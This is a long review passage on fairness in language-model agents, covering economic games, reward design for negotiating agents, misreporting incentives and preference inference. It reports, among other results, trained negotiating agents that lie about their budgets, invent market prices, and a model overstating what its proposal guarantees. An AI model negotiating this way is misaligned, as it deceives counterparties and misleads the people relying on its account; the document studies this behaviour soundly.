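Cook and colleagues also ran a version in which the other player chose which share to take. A selfish player and a fair player would both split the money evenly in this version, and all the models they tested on it came close to doing so. The near-zero gifts in the dictator game are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to divide money.

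They then fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula that allows some randomness in choices, and concluded that nearly all the models showed more aversion to inequality than people do. They swap Fehr and Schmidt's α and β. In the original notation, and converted from logarithms, β was about 1.5 to 3.7 for every model they could estimate except Llama 4 Maverick, for which it was about 0.2. They could not estimate Gemma 3's weights because it always gave nothing.

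The sizes of these estimates are hard to trust. As the model is written, a dictator's choices depend on only two quantities:

- (2β − 1)/λ, which controls how strongly the dictator prefers an even split to giving less
- (1 + 2α)/λ, which controls how strongly the dictator prefers an even split to giving more

The choices determine only two quantities, which isn't enough to estimate α, β and the amount of randomness, λ, separately. For example, an agent with α = 2, β = 1.5 and λ = 0.3 would make every offer exactly as often as one with α = 0, β = 0.7 and λ = 0.06. The choices can show whether β is above 0.5, but they can't show that a model is more averse to inequality than people are.

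Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated α and β from the ultimatum game instead. They used Gemma-7B, a small open model, with pots of 2 to 10 units and 100 repetitions of each setup. They estimated α from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, and β from its average offer as a proposer. They found α ≈ 0.45 and β ≈ 0.54, whereas people usually have a higher α than β. They conclude that the model puts more weight on avoiding an unfair advantage than on rejecting an unfair offer.

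The model accepted nearly any positive offer, so α is probably low, but the figure of 0.45 is not reliable. Offers had to be whole numbers, so the smallest positive offer was 1 unit. Accepting 1 unit out of N is worth 1 − α(N − 2) to the responder, so a responder who accepts it must have an α of at most 1/(N − 2). That limit is 0.5 for a pot of 4 but 0.125 for a pot of 10, so a model that accepts 1 unit out of 10 can't have an α of 0.45 under this formula.

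When Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female identities, offers averaged 46–48%. A selfish proposer might offer about the same if it expected low offers to be rejected, which is another problem with the estimate of β. The reversed order may be real, but a dictator game with the same model would measure β better.

### Punishing unfair splits

A model can also show concern for fairness by paying to punish someone who treated a third party unfairly. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants, which they created by giving different personas to four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. A dictator divided 30 points with a receiver. An observer with 10 points could then pay to cut the dictator's earnings to zero, at a price that varied by round from 0 to 9 points.

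People punished more often as the split became less equal, and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people overall. Their punishment rate jumped between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split, then stayed high. They also responded less to cost than people did, although the reasoning models responded more than the other two. GPT-3.5 even punished more often when punishment cost more.

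Inequity aversion as Fehr and Schmidt define it doesn't explain this jump. With a 15–15 split, an observer who does nothing is 5 points behind each of the others. With 16–14, the observer is 6 points behind one and 4 behind the other, which is the same in total. Punishing brings the dictator down to zero in both cases, but with 16–14 it leaves the observer one point less behind the receiver than with 15–15. In the three-player formula, this makes punishment only α/2 points more attractive, and each further step towards 20–10 adds the same amount. The models seem instead to have followed a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

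In the main version of the experiment, people and models rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before deciding whether to punish. Both punished less when Liu and colleagues left these questions out. The questions also made models more likely to punish small inequalities and less sensitive to the cost of punishing. Liu and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions, but the questions may instead have drawn attention to the unfair split. An agent that isn't asked about its feelings before deciding may punish unfair splits less readily.

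An agent that behaved this way with its user's money could spend 9 points to punish a difference of 2. A designer could prevent this by limiting what the agent may spend on punishment.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents in one market

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares 216 people, two language models and Bayesian agents in a longer bargaining game. Three players start with 10 chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Each player proposes three trades, and the others accept or reject them.

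Suppose Ann has a blue chip worth $0.20 to her and $0.90 to Ben, and green chips are worth $0.50 each to both of them. If Ben gives Ann one green chip for the blue one, Ann gains $0.30 and Ben gains $0.40. Ann could ask for two green chips, but Ben would then lose $0.10 and should refuse. Neither knows what the blue chip is worth to the other, so each has to guess how much to ask for.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* measures each group's gains as a share of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. The Bayesian agents reached 74–80%, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, language models reached up to 62% and people reached 59%. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

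GPT-4o and people reached similar totals but traded differently. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left much of the gain to the other players, and other copies of the model usually accepted them. People's proposals looked fairer by the usual norms, but other people rejected them more often. An evaluator who looked only at the total would miss these differences.

The Bayesian agents chose the trade with the highest expected immediate gain and assumed that a partner would accept any trade that made it better off. They were optimal only in a limited sense, because they did not plan the whole game. Their assumption held in these tests because each group contained only one type of player, and a Bayesian agent does accept any profitable trade. People who cared about fairness might have refused such trades. Because no group mixed player types, the results also don't show whether GPT-4o's concessions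 would leave it worse off against a person or a Bayesian agent.

### Why the results conflict

Gemma 3 gave nothing as dictator in Cook and colleagues' study and offered 23% in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game. A strategic player could make both choices. A smaller, older Gemma model offered close to half in Corazzini and colleagues' version of the ultimatum game.

Offers and cooperation rates vary widely between model versions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 Mini only 6%. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini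 3 Flash. Size also matters, since GPT-5.4, which is larger than GPT-5 Mini, cooperated 48% of the time. Affonso ran only one trial per setup for the most capable models, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Llama 4 Scout's gift rose from about 1% to 45% when its role changed from adviser to Player A. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, Llama 3.3 was also less generous when it advised a person. The models may treat being asked for advice as a request to maximise the user's payoff, and playing for themselves as a chance to be considerate, but nobody has tested this directly. Cook and colleagues found that describing the choice as a currency exchange made models more selfish.

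The wording of the instructions and the answer form could affect the results. Araujo and Uhlig told models that they had a sum "to distribute", then asked them to enter the other player's share in a field called "distribute". A model that entered the whole sum may have misread the form. In Polachek and colleagues' study, the original instructions were written to encourage low offers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those from a neutral prompt.

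The studies also seem to disagree about stakes, partly because they used different standards. Araujo and Uhlig fitted an overall trend and found that offers fell as stakes rose for four of their six models. Polachek and colleagues looked for a fall at every step and found it in only one of ten. When they also fitted a trend, most of their models showed a decline, though a smaller one than people's. Since no model would receive the money, it is unclear why stakes should matter, except that people's offers in the training text depend on them.

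Many models move towards higher payoffs when they are set to reason. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models chose more consistently and came closer to maximising expected value when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. This is consistent with Phi 4 Reasoning recommending lower gifts than Phi 4 as an adviser (30% compared with 52%). But the two models gave almost the same amount when they played Player A, so the effect of reasoning on generosity varies.

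Finally, the models' training data probably included descriptions of these games. Phi 4's stated reason for giving 40% in the dictator game was that responders commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Gemma 3's reason for giving almost nothing was that the other player would probably accept something rather than nothing. Both reasons fit the ultimatum game, but in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, a refusal would have given the proposer the whole pot. These models may have been recalling a famous experiment instead of responding to the rules they were given. Araujo and Uhlig think that copying from the literature played little or no role in their results, but they base this on the models' stated reasons, which may not mention copying even if it occurred. Copying is less likely in the game with coloured chips because its rules are new.

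### What a behavioural test can establish

Asking the same question 150 times gives a precise estimate of how one version of a model answers that question, but it does not show how the model would answer a reworded one. A company that wants to know how its negotiating agent will behave should therefore vary the wording, use the instructions the agent will receive, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

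Comparing a model's behavior in two situations, as Polachek and colleagues did with the ultimatum and dictator games, usually reveals more than a single offer. The last round of a repeated game can be compared with earlier rounds in the same way. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Averaging all ten rounds would make the two models look more alike than they are.

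These comparisons can rule out some explanations, but a model that gives the same amount in the ultimatum and dictator games may still be following a habit, a politeness rule or a remembered result. If so, it may behave differently in a new situation. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found that preferences estimated from standard tests do not consistently predict what models do in social dilemmas.

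## Training language models to negotiate, with and without fairness in the reward

A developer who thinks a language model gives away too much, or too little, can train it to negotiate differently. The training reward can be only the model's own payoff, a comparison of that payoff with a reasonable deal, or a score based on a solution that is supposed to suit both sides. The choice affects how often the parties reach a deal, how much they gain together, and how they split the gain.

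### Rewarding the agent's own payoff

Researchers tried a selfish reward in 2017 with a game called Deal or No Deal. Two agents exchange messages to divide some books, hats and balls, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate human negotiators, then had it practise against itself with its own points as the reward. The second stage destroyed the balance between the two sides' results, according to *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026). Singh also cites later work in which selfish agents reached nearly equal divisions after a suitable sequence of training tasks.

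A much larger model learned to bargain hard in an experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

(B − P)/(B − C)

which is its share of the available gain. With a budget of $100 and a cost of $60, a price of $80 earns 0.5 and a price of $65 earns 0.875. A failed negotiation earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software stopped it from selling below cost.

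The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. The seller then refused so often that the deal rate fell to its lowest point in training. The buyer raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again without losing as many deals. Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 new products. The table shows how the available gain was divided.

| Recipient | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
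| Buyer | 18% | 77% |
| Seller | 56% | 15% |
| Nobody, because there was no deal | 27% | 8% |

Liu and colleagues report only that the deal rate rose from 73% to 92% and that the buyer's share of the gain from completed deals rose from 24% to 84%. The table follows from these figures, because the seller gets whatever the buyer does not. Training increased the joint gain but cut the seller's gain by nearly three quarters.

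The joint gain looks less impressive against a stronger seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal 75% of the time, while an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer did so 91% of the time. The trained buyer still earned more for itself, with an average reward of 0.41 compared with 0.18. (Liu and colleagues also give 0.41 as its share of completed deals, but both figures can't be right when a quarter of negotiations earned nothing. If 0.41 is the average reward, its share was about 54%.)

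The buyer's tactics included false claims. In one negotiation, it had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and told the seller it could go no higher than $30. The seller accepted $30.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found a conflict between getting good terms and completing deals. The researchers trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate synthetic negotiations and then by reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger opponent. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but lowered the models' share somewhat. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss.

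Winning a larger share does not have to mean closing fewer deals. In their tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five untrained models, the model with the largest share also had the highest deal rate. When selling, it opened far above its cost, then conceded enough to close the deal. Buyers that conceded quickly had the smallest shares and the lowest deal rates. As in the previous experiment, the two sides bargained only over price, so one side's share determined the other's.

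### Contracts with several terms

If a contract has several terms, one side can gain without the other losing. Suppose later delivery raises the seller's utility by 3 and lowers the buyer's by 1, while a longer warranty raises the buyer's utility by 3 and lowers the seller's by 1. Agreeing to both leaves each side 2 better off. A seller that cares only about its own utility has a reason to look for such exchanges, but it can also push for a higher price.

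To see which it does, a researcher must measure the buyer's utility separately, as *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* does. The sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms. Their reward was their own utility, apart from the small penalties and the fixed penalty for no deal described earlier. Utility runs from 0 for a party's worst contract to 1 for its best. The table compares trained sellers with untrained ones, using only negotiations that both completed. The learning rate controls how much the algorithm changes the model in each update.

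| Seller's parameters | Learning rate | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | base | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion | base | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | base | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5 billion | 3 × base | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12 billion | 3 × base | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | 3 × base | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
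| 2.3 billion | 10 × base | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

About 90% of the two largest sellers' gain came out of the buyer's share at the base rate, compared with about half at three times that rate. The two 31-billion-parameter sellers achieved almost the same utility, although one took nearly twice as much from the buyer, so an evaluator who measured only the seller's utility would miss this difference.

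All these sellers had the same reward, so the reward alone did not determine how much the buyer lost. A higher learning rate may have reduced the buyer's losses, but this is uncertain because each seller was trained only once, and those at the base rate trained for about twice as many steps as the others.

Results from completed deals also don't show how often negotiations fail. The smallest seller at the base rate got better terms but closed fewer deals, so its overall score barely changed.

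### Comparing the payoff with a reasonable deal

SocialRL, a training method from Microsoft, takes into account that six points out of ten may be an excellent result in one negotiation and a poor one in another. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model in six kinds of negotiation, including Deal or No Deal.

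In that game, they calculate a reference point m for each agent, which is the most it could get from a division that is both Pareto-optimal and envy-free. In job negotiations, m comes from the contract that gives the worse-off side as much as possible. If the agent's utility is z, on a scale from 0 to 1, its reward is

[σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and rises fastest around m.

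Suppose two agents value all the items identically, so the reference point is 0.5 for both. An agent that gets 6 of its 10 points earns a reward of 0.64. If one agent wants only books and the other only hats, both can get all 10 points, so the reference point is 1. An agent that gets 6 points then earns a reward of only 0.23.

This reward always rises with the agent's own utility, whatever the other side's payoff, and an agent that takes everything earns the maximum of 1. It is therefore not a fairness term, even though its reference point comes from fair divisions.

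The reference point changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose m is 0.5 and the agent can accept 0.3 now or hold out for 0.5, with nothing if the talks fail. If its reward were its utility, it would hold out only if the chance of success were above 60%, but the S-shaped reward lowers that threshold to 46%. When the choice is between a certain 0.7 and a possible 0.9, the S-shaped reward raises the threshold from 78% to 81%. The agent therefore has more reason to resist a poor deal and slightly less reason to gamble on a very good one. This resembles the penalty for being behind in the Fehr–Schmidt model, but the S-shaped reward has no penalty for being ahead.

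Two of the six negotiations are only about price, and the reward in these is the agent's share of the price range. In one of them, the buyer's average opening offer fell from 96% of its limit to 36%. The buyer captured 84% of the available gain, which leaves the seller at most 16%. In a scheduling task, the trained agent obtained its user's favourite time in 38% of cases, compared with 16% for a model trained on another task. But it arranged a meeting in only 74% of cases, compared with 92% for the other model, and a failed request also leaves the other person without a meeting. Hua and colleagues judge each agent by its own user's utility, so the results don't measure the joint gain in negotiations with several terms.

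Training also introduced some dishonesty. After an initial stage of imitation, the share of the buyer's messages in one game that cited market prices rose from 4% to 30%. The game supplied no market data, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the agent made up some of these prices.

A reward based on human judgments doesn't necessarily value the other side's payoff either. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to choose the better of two negotiations, and fitted a score to their choices. The score combines the buyer's share of the gain, how far the buyer moved the seller from the initial price, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. It predicted people's choices better than profit alone. But for a given item, the score always rises as the price falls, so a higher payoff for the seller means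 a lower score for the buyer.

### Rewarding a joint solution

In *Learning to Negotiate*, two copies of a model argue about a dilemma from opposing positions, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. In each round of training, one copy learns and the other stays fixed. A separate language model decides whether they have agreed, then scores the proposed solution from 0 to 5 against a general standard that includes benevolence and understanding. If they don't agree, the reward is 0.

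The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97% during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Practice at negotiating seems to matter. A model trained on the same standard without a partner became worse at resolving conflicts than the original model. A judge preferred its solutions in about 40% of comparisons, compared with about 60% for the model that practised with a partner.

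These results don't show that the solutions were fair. The reward has no separate score for each side, and the study acknowledges that it did not measure how well the solutions met both agents' objectives. It also notes that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

In one of its examples, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent must protect confidentiality, and the other must pursue justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes encouraging the client to confess voluntarily. This fully protects confidentiality, but if the client refuses, the prisoner gets nothing. The judge preferred this answer to the original model's, partly because the original model overpromised that the prisoner would go free. But the trained model also wrote that its approach "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". A judge that scores only the final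 text can miss such a one-sided result.

### Fine-tuning on moral preferences

A developer can train a model without a judge by calculating what an agent with chosen preferences would do and training the model to imitate it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They solved simple games for a "rational" player, which maximises its own payoff, and a "moral" player, which also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They then trained one version of the model on each player's reasoning and choices.

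The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, whose work Lu and colleagues draw on, express this second idea as

(1 − κ) · own payoff + κ · own payoff if the other player did the same

where κ is the weight on morality. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting against a cooperator is worth −2κ and cooperating is worth −1. The player therefore cooperates if κ is above one half, and the same threshold applies against a defector.

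This kind of morality doesn't necessarily favour equal splits. Suppose everyone in an ultimatum game offered $1 out of $10 and accepted such offers. Somebody equally likely to play either role would average $5, the same as if everyone offered $5. The moral term in the formula rewards reaching a deal, however the players divide the money. A designer who wants even splits would have to add something like inequity aversion.

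Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices for two competing firms. Here the competitive price is the equilibrium price when each firm maximises its own profit.

| Model | Prompt that encourages collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | near the monopoly price | slightly above the competitive price |
| Rational version | moderately above the competitive price | at the competitive price |
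| Moral version | above the competitive price, but lowest of the three | well below the competitive price |

The moral version's low prices would benefit customers, but the formula should have led to higher ones. If both firms always charged the same price, each would earn most at the monopoly price, so a player who asked only what would happen if the other firm did the same would raise prices. The model may have learned a broader idea of moral behaviour that includes customers. In any case, training on examples from one formula did not make the model follow that formula in a new setting.

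In SocialRL, training on one of the two price negotiations greatly improved the model's results in the other, but training on scheduling made it worse at negotiating prices and job contracts. A developer who trains an agent to be fair in one kind of negotiation should test it in the others.

### Enforcing fairness when the system is used

Singh argues that training cannot reliably make deals fair, and that a system should enforce fairness each time it is used. The evidence includes the 2017 result and later negotiators trained for their own gain. These examples show that selfish training doesn't guarantee fairness, but they say little about how reliably training for fairness would work. The general point is still reasonable, because training only makes a behavior more likely, and a model may act differently with an unfamiliar partner.

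Singh's system is a neutral adviser that recommends a division to both parties rather than negotiating. It uses a *diffusion model*, which gradually turns random numbers into a realistic output, to produce a utility for each party in 200 steps. At each step, the system raises any utility that is below that party's fallback or "security level", and moves the two utilities closer together. A party's security level is the value of its favourite half of the items, with the number of items rounded up, so with three items it is the value of its favourite two.

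These corrections had a large effect in two sets of real negotiations between people, one about camping supplies and the other from Deal or No Deal. They raised the share of cases in which the recommendations gave both parties more than their fallbacks from 7% to 100% in the first set and from 4% to 99.7% in the second. Singh also included a fairness penalty in training, but as printed it depends only on the training data, so it can't affect what the model learns. The comparison therefore doesn't test fairness training.

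More seriously, the reported fairness is inconsistent with the utilities of the recommended divisions. Each party's utilities add up to 1, so its best two items out of three are worth at least 0.67, and two parties at their security levels would have at least 1.33 between them. In the camping negotiations, however, the system's final recommended divisions total only 1.07 on average. Together, the parties must therefore fall short by at least 0.26 on average, but Singh reports a shortfall of 0.008.

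The discrepancy arises because Singh measures the system's shortfall before the system converts its ideal utilities into an actual division of the items. The Nash solution's reported shortfall of 0.397 is based on actual divisions, so the system's much lower figure is not evidence that people would receive fairer deals. The system's total utility does come from actual divisions, and it was at most about 3% below the Nash solution's.

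A limit at the point of use would be more convincing if it applied to the final deal. For example, software could be barred from signing any contract that gave either side less than 40% of the gain. Every signed contract would then meet the standard, but some deals would be lost. Applying the limit would also require knowing what the contract was worth to each side.

### When one side misreports its cost

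Suppose a seller's cost is $60 and a buyer's limit is $100. Splitting the $40 gain evenly puts the price at the midpoint, $80. If the seller reports a cost of $70, the price rises to $85. The table shows what happens under this rule when one or both sides misreport.

| Seller's reported cost | Buyer's reported limit | "Fair" price | Seller's true gain | Buyer's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $100 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
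| $70 | $100 | $85 | $25 | $15 |
| $70 | $90 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| $85 | $80 | no deal | $0 | $0 |

A fairness reward computed from the reports would rate the deal in the second row as fair, because each side appears to gain $15. If the parties traded at $80 after the same false report, the seller would appear to gain $10 and the buyer $20. The reward would therefore penalise the price that is actually fair. If the seller's agent is also learning, it will learn that each extra dollar of reported cost earns it another 50 cents, as long as the deal goes through.

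In a simulation, the designer knows the true costs and can use them to calculate the reward accurately. After training, however, a buyer's agent that has learned to aim for equal gains must estimate the seller's cost from what the seller claims. If it accepts the false $70, it will offer $5 more. A selfish buyer's agent would raise its offer only if it expected the seller to refuse otherwise. The fairness objective gives the other side another reason to lie, and agents trained for their own gain already make false claims about their limits and market prices.

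If both sides exaggerate, some worthwhile deals fail. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this in 1983 for a rule that sets the price midway between two sealed reports. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's limit are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and each side knows only its own. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost c reports 2c/3 + 25 and a buyer with limit b reports 2b/3 + 8.33. They trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. A seller with a cost of $60 and a buyer with a limit of $80 would report $65 and $61.67, so they would not trade and would lose a possible gain of $20. On average, the parties get 84% of the gain that honest reports would give them.

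A better formula cannot remove the problem completely. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about trade between a buyer and a seller with private values. Under standard conditions, no rule can at once give both sides a reason to be honest, leave neither worse off than without a deal, operate without outside money, and complete every worthwhile trade. A fixed price of $80 would remove the reason to lie, because neither side's report could change the price. But a seller with a cost of $85 would then not trade with a buyer willing to pay up to $100.

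Reading the conversation might help a system detect false reports. Singh tested this by swapping each party's two favourite items in its declared preferences while leaving the true order in the dialogue. The version that read the dialogue produced slightly more true utility than the one that did not, but it had an advantage even when nobody misreported, and the advantage did not grow steadily as false reports became more common. The test is therefore little evidence that the system was correcting for false reports. In the real negotiations, reading the dialogue made no clear difference.

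The fairness calculation is more dependable when it is based on facts the other side can check, such as supplier invoices or recent sale prices. This works better for a seller's cost than for a buyer's limit, which may depend on how much the buyer wants the item.

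## Reading an agent's fairness preferences from its choices and its internals

A buyer can check a seller's costs against invoices, but has to infer the preferences of the seller's agent from its choices, or from activity inside the model if the developer allows access. Several motives often fit the same evidence.

### Several motives for one offer

An agent that offers half of $10 in the ultimatum game may dislike getting more than the responder, or it may be selfish and expect the responder to refuse anything less. A preference is *identifiable* if no other preference explains the observed behaviour equally well, so neither preference is identifiable from this offer.

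The dictator game separates these motives because it removes the risk of refusal. Asking the agents for their reasons is a weaker test, because in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment the models' stated reasons included fear of rejection even when their offers were more generous than that fear could explain.

Other motives are possible. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models people who may dislike inequality and may also have a moral concern, with weight κ. In this model, someone who doesn't mind being behind (α = 0) accepts any offer, whatever the value of κ, but offers more as κ rises. Someone with α = 0.5 and κ above 0.46 offers exactly the minimum they would accept themselves. Observing an agent as both proposer and responder is therefore more informative than observing it only as a proposer. If it offers a lot but accepts almost anything, a dislike of being behind is an unlikely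 explanation for its offers.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what reward could have produced an agent's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour can't determine the reward without further assumptions.

A designer could change the reward of a Cleanup agent with a discount factor of 0.9 by adding 0.9 when the agent arrives at the dirty water, subtracting 0.1 for each further step it stays, and subtracting 1 when it leaves. If it stays for one further step, the discounted changes add up to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.81 × 1 = 0. They also cancel out for a visit of any other length, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. But an analyst who inferred the changed reward might conclude that the agent enjoys going to the water.

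In general, a designer can give every situation s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. In the example, Φ is 1 at the water and 0 elsewhere. For the agents in the lecture note, which usually but not always choose the better action, two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ by a term of this kind, provided the discount factor and the rules of the environment are the same.

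### Observing an agent with different partners

The problem becomes harder when agents also care about each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent i, in a group of n agents, maximises

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · (sum of rₖ over the other agents)

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and λᵢ is its altruism weight. An agent with λ = 0 ignores the others. With λ = 1, it values their average reward as much as its own, and with λ = −1 it values harming them as much as helping itself.

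Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching a single group leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows every λ. The reason is the same as in the Cleanup example.

If the observer doesn't know λ, altruism can also look like an unusual taste. Suppose Ann's agent spends 1 unit of effort passing an onion to Ben's agent. It might get a reward of 2 for the act of passing onions. Or it might get no such reward but have λ = 0.5, while Ben's agent gains 4 from the onion. In both cases, passing the onion is worth 1 overall to Ann's agent. To tell the two apart, the observer can pair Ann's agent with Cat's, which has no use for onions. Ann's agent will keep passing them if it is rewarded for the act itself, and stop if it is altruistic.

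This test works only if the observer knows that Cat's agent has no use for onions, which may require watching it with other partners too. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore consider a set with one more agent than fits in a group, and suppose that the observer sees every agent in two groups, which can take as few as three groups in total. If an agent's actions have sufficiently different consequences in its two groups, the observed behaviour determines every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the observer knows how randomly the agents choose, and it is hard to check in practice whether the consequences differ enough.

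In simulated three-player games, Villin and Dimitrakakis compared data from four groups with the same amount of data from one group. Their main method's error in estimating λ was 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with one, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Another of their methods, which correctly assumed the particular noisy way the simulated agents made choices, had an error of only 0.059 with one group. The right assumptions can partly make up for a lack of different partners, but an observer of real agents wouldn't know whether the assumptions were right.

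They also tested whether a designer could use the estimates to build a helpful partner. In a small simulated kitchen, two of three chefs work each shift. One is rewarded for cooking, one for delivering dishes and one for both. All are selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. An AI partner then replaces one chef and maximises that chef's estimated reward plus a chosen weight times its teammate's estimated reward. Lower is better in both columns of the table.

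| How the AI partner learned | Error in chefs' estimated rewards | Error in the teammate's result |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, three groups | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Main method, one group | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method, one group | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | 0.548 |

With the earlier method, giving the AI partner a higher altruism weight did not help its teammate and sometimes made things worse. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe such a partner as adversarial, although it was trying to help and failed because it misjudged what its teammate wanted. An agent that tries to be fair to a stranger could make the same mistake.

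The altruism estimates were less impressive than the reward estimates. For the main method with three groups, the altruism error was 0.008. If random guesses range from −5 to 5, the limits set in the experiments, this means a typical error of at least 0.26 in λ, slightly more than the whole range of the chefs' true weights.

An altruism weight also doesn't measure fairness. For two agents, λ = 1 means maximising the sum of payoffs, which ignores how they are divided. Someone with Fehr–Schmidt preferences has a different altruism weight when ahead than when behind. When ahead, their utility is (1 − β) · own payoff + β · other's payoff, which is equivalent to λ = β/(1 − β), or 1.5 if β = 0.6. When behind, they act as if λ = −α/(1 + α), or −1/3 if α = 0.5. An observer who assumed a constant λ would get an estimate that depended on how often the person was ahead.

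### Preferences in tests and in games

Abels and colleagues included inequality in their model and compared two ways of measuring a language model's preferences. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 instruments, most of them adapted from experiments with people, and in three social dilemmas. The instruments ask for one-off choices, such as how to allocate money between two people. The dilemmas last up to five rounds and involve a partner that follows a rule described in the prompt.

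If X is the model's own money, Y its partner's money and E an environmental outcome, the assumed utility is proportional to

m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + e · E

where m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of the weight on money. The sizes of m, q and e add up to 1, and a negative q means that the model likes inequality. Because a model that contributes little may simply be planning badly, Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead it looked and how consistently it chose the better option.

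In the instruments, all three models put about equal weight on their own and their partner's money, so a was about 0.5. In all three games, they put almost no weight on their partner's money, so a was close to 0. Suppose a model gets back 0.6 of each token it contributes to a public good, a net loss of 0.4, and its partner gets 0.8. A model with a = 0.5 then contributes everything, and one with a = 0 contributes nothing. The models also put less weight on the environment in the games than in the instruments.

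Poor planning can't fully explain the gap. Abels and colleagues looked separately at the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for, and the models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the instruments predicted. A generous-looking result doesn't show altruism either. In the common-pool game, overcrowding reduces everyone's returns, so a selfish model can raise its own earnings by taking less, which can leave its partner with plenty.

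The weight on inequality, q, was near zero in both settings. Even a very small q can produce the even splits that many models choose in the dictator game. If a = 0.45, giving away one more dollar lowers the model's utility by 0.1m but also narrows the gap by two dollars, which raises it by 2q, so any q above 0.05m is enough to make an even split the best choice. The formula also treats being ahead and being behind alike, so a model that disliked being behind but enjoyed being ahead might appear indifferent to inequality.

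The method can detect a strong concern for equality. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 persona profiles that described in words what the models should value. When the models were instructed to care only about reducing inequality, the average estimate of q in the games was 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Less extreme instructions were harder to tell apart. Profiles meant to give money a weight of 1/3 and 1/2 led to average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. So a user who asks an agent to balance profit and fairness can't be sure what balance it will strike.

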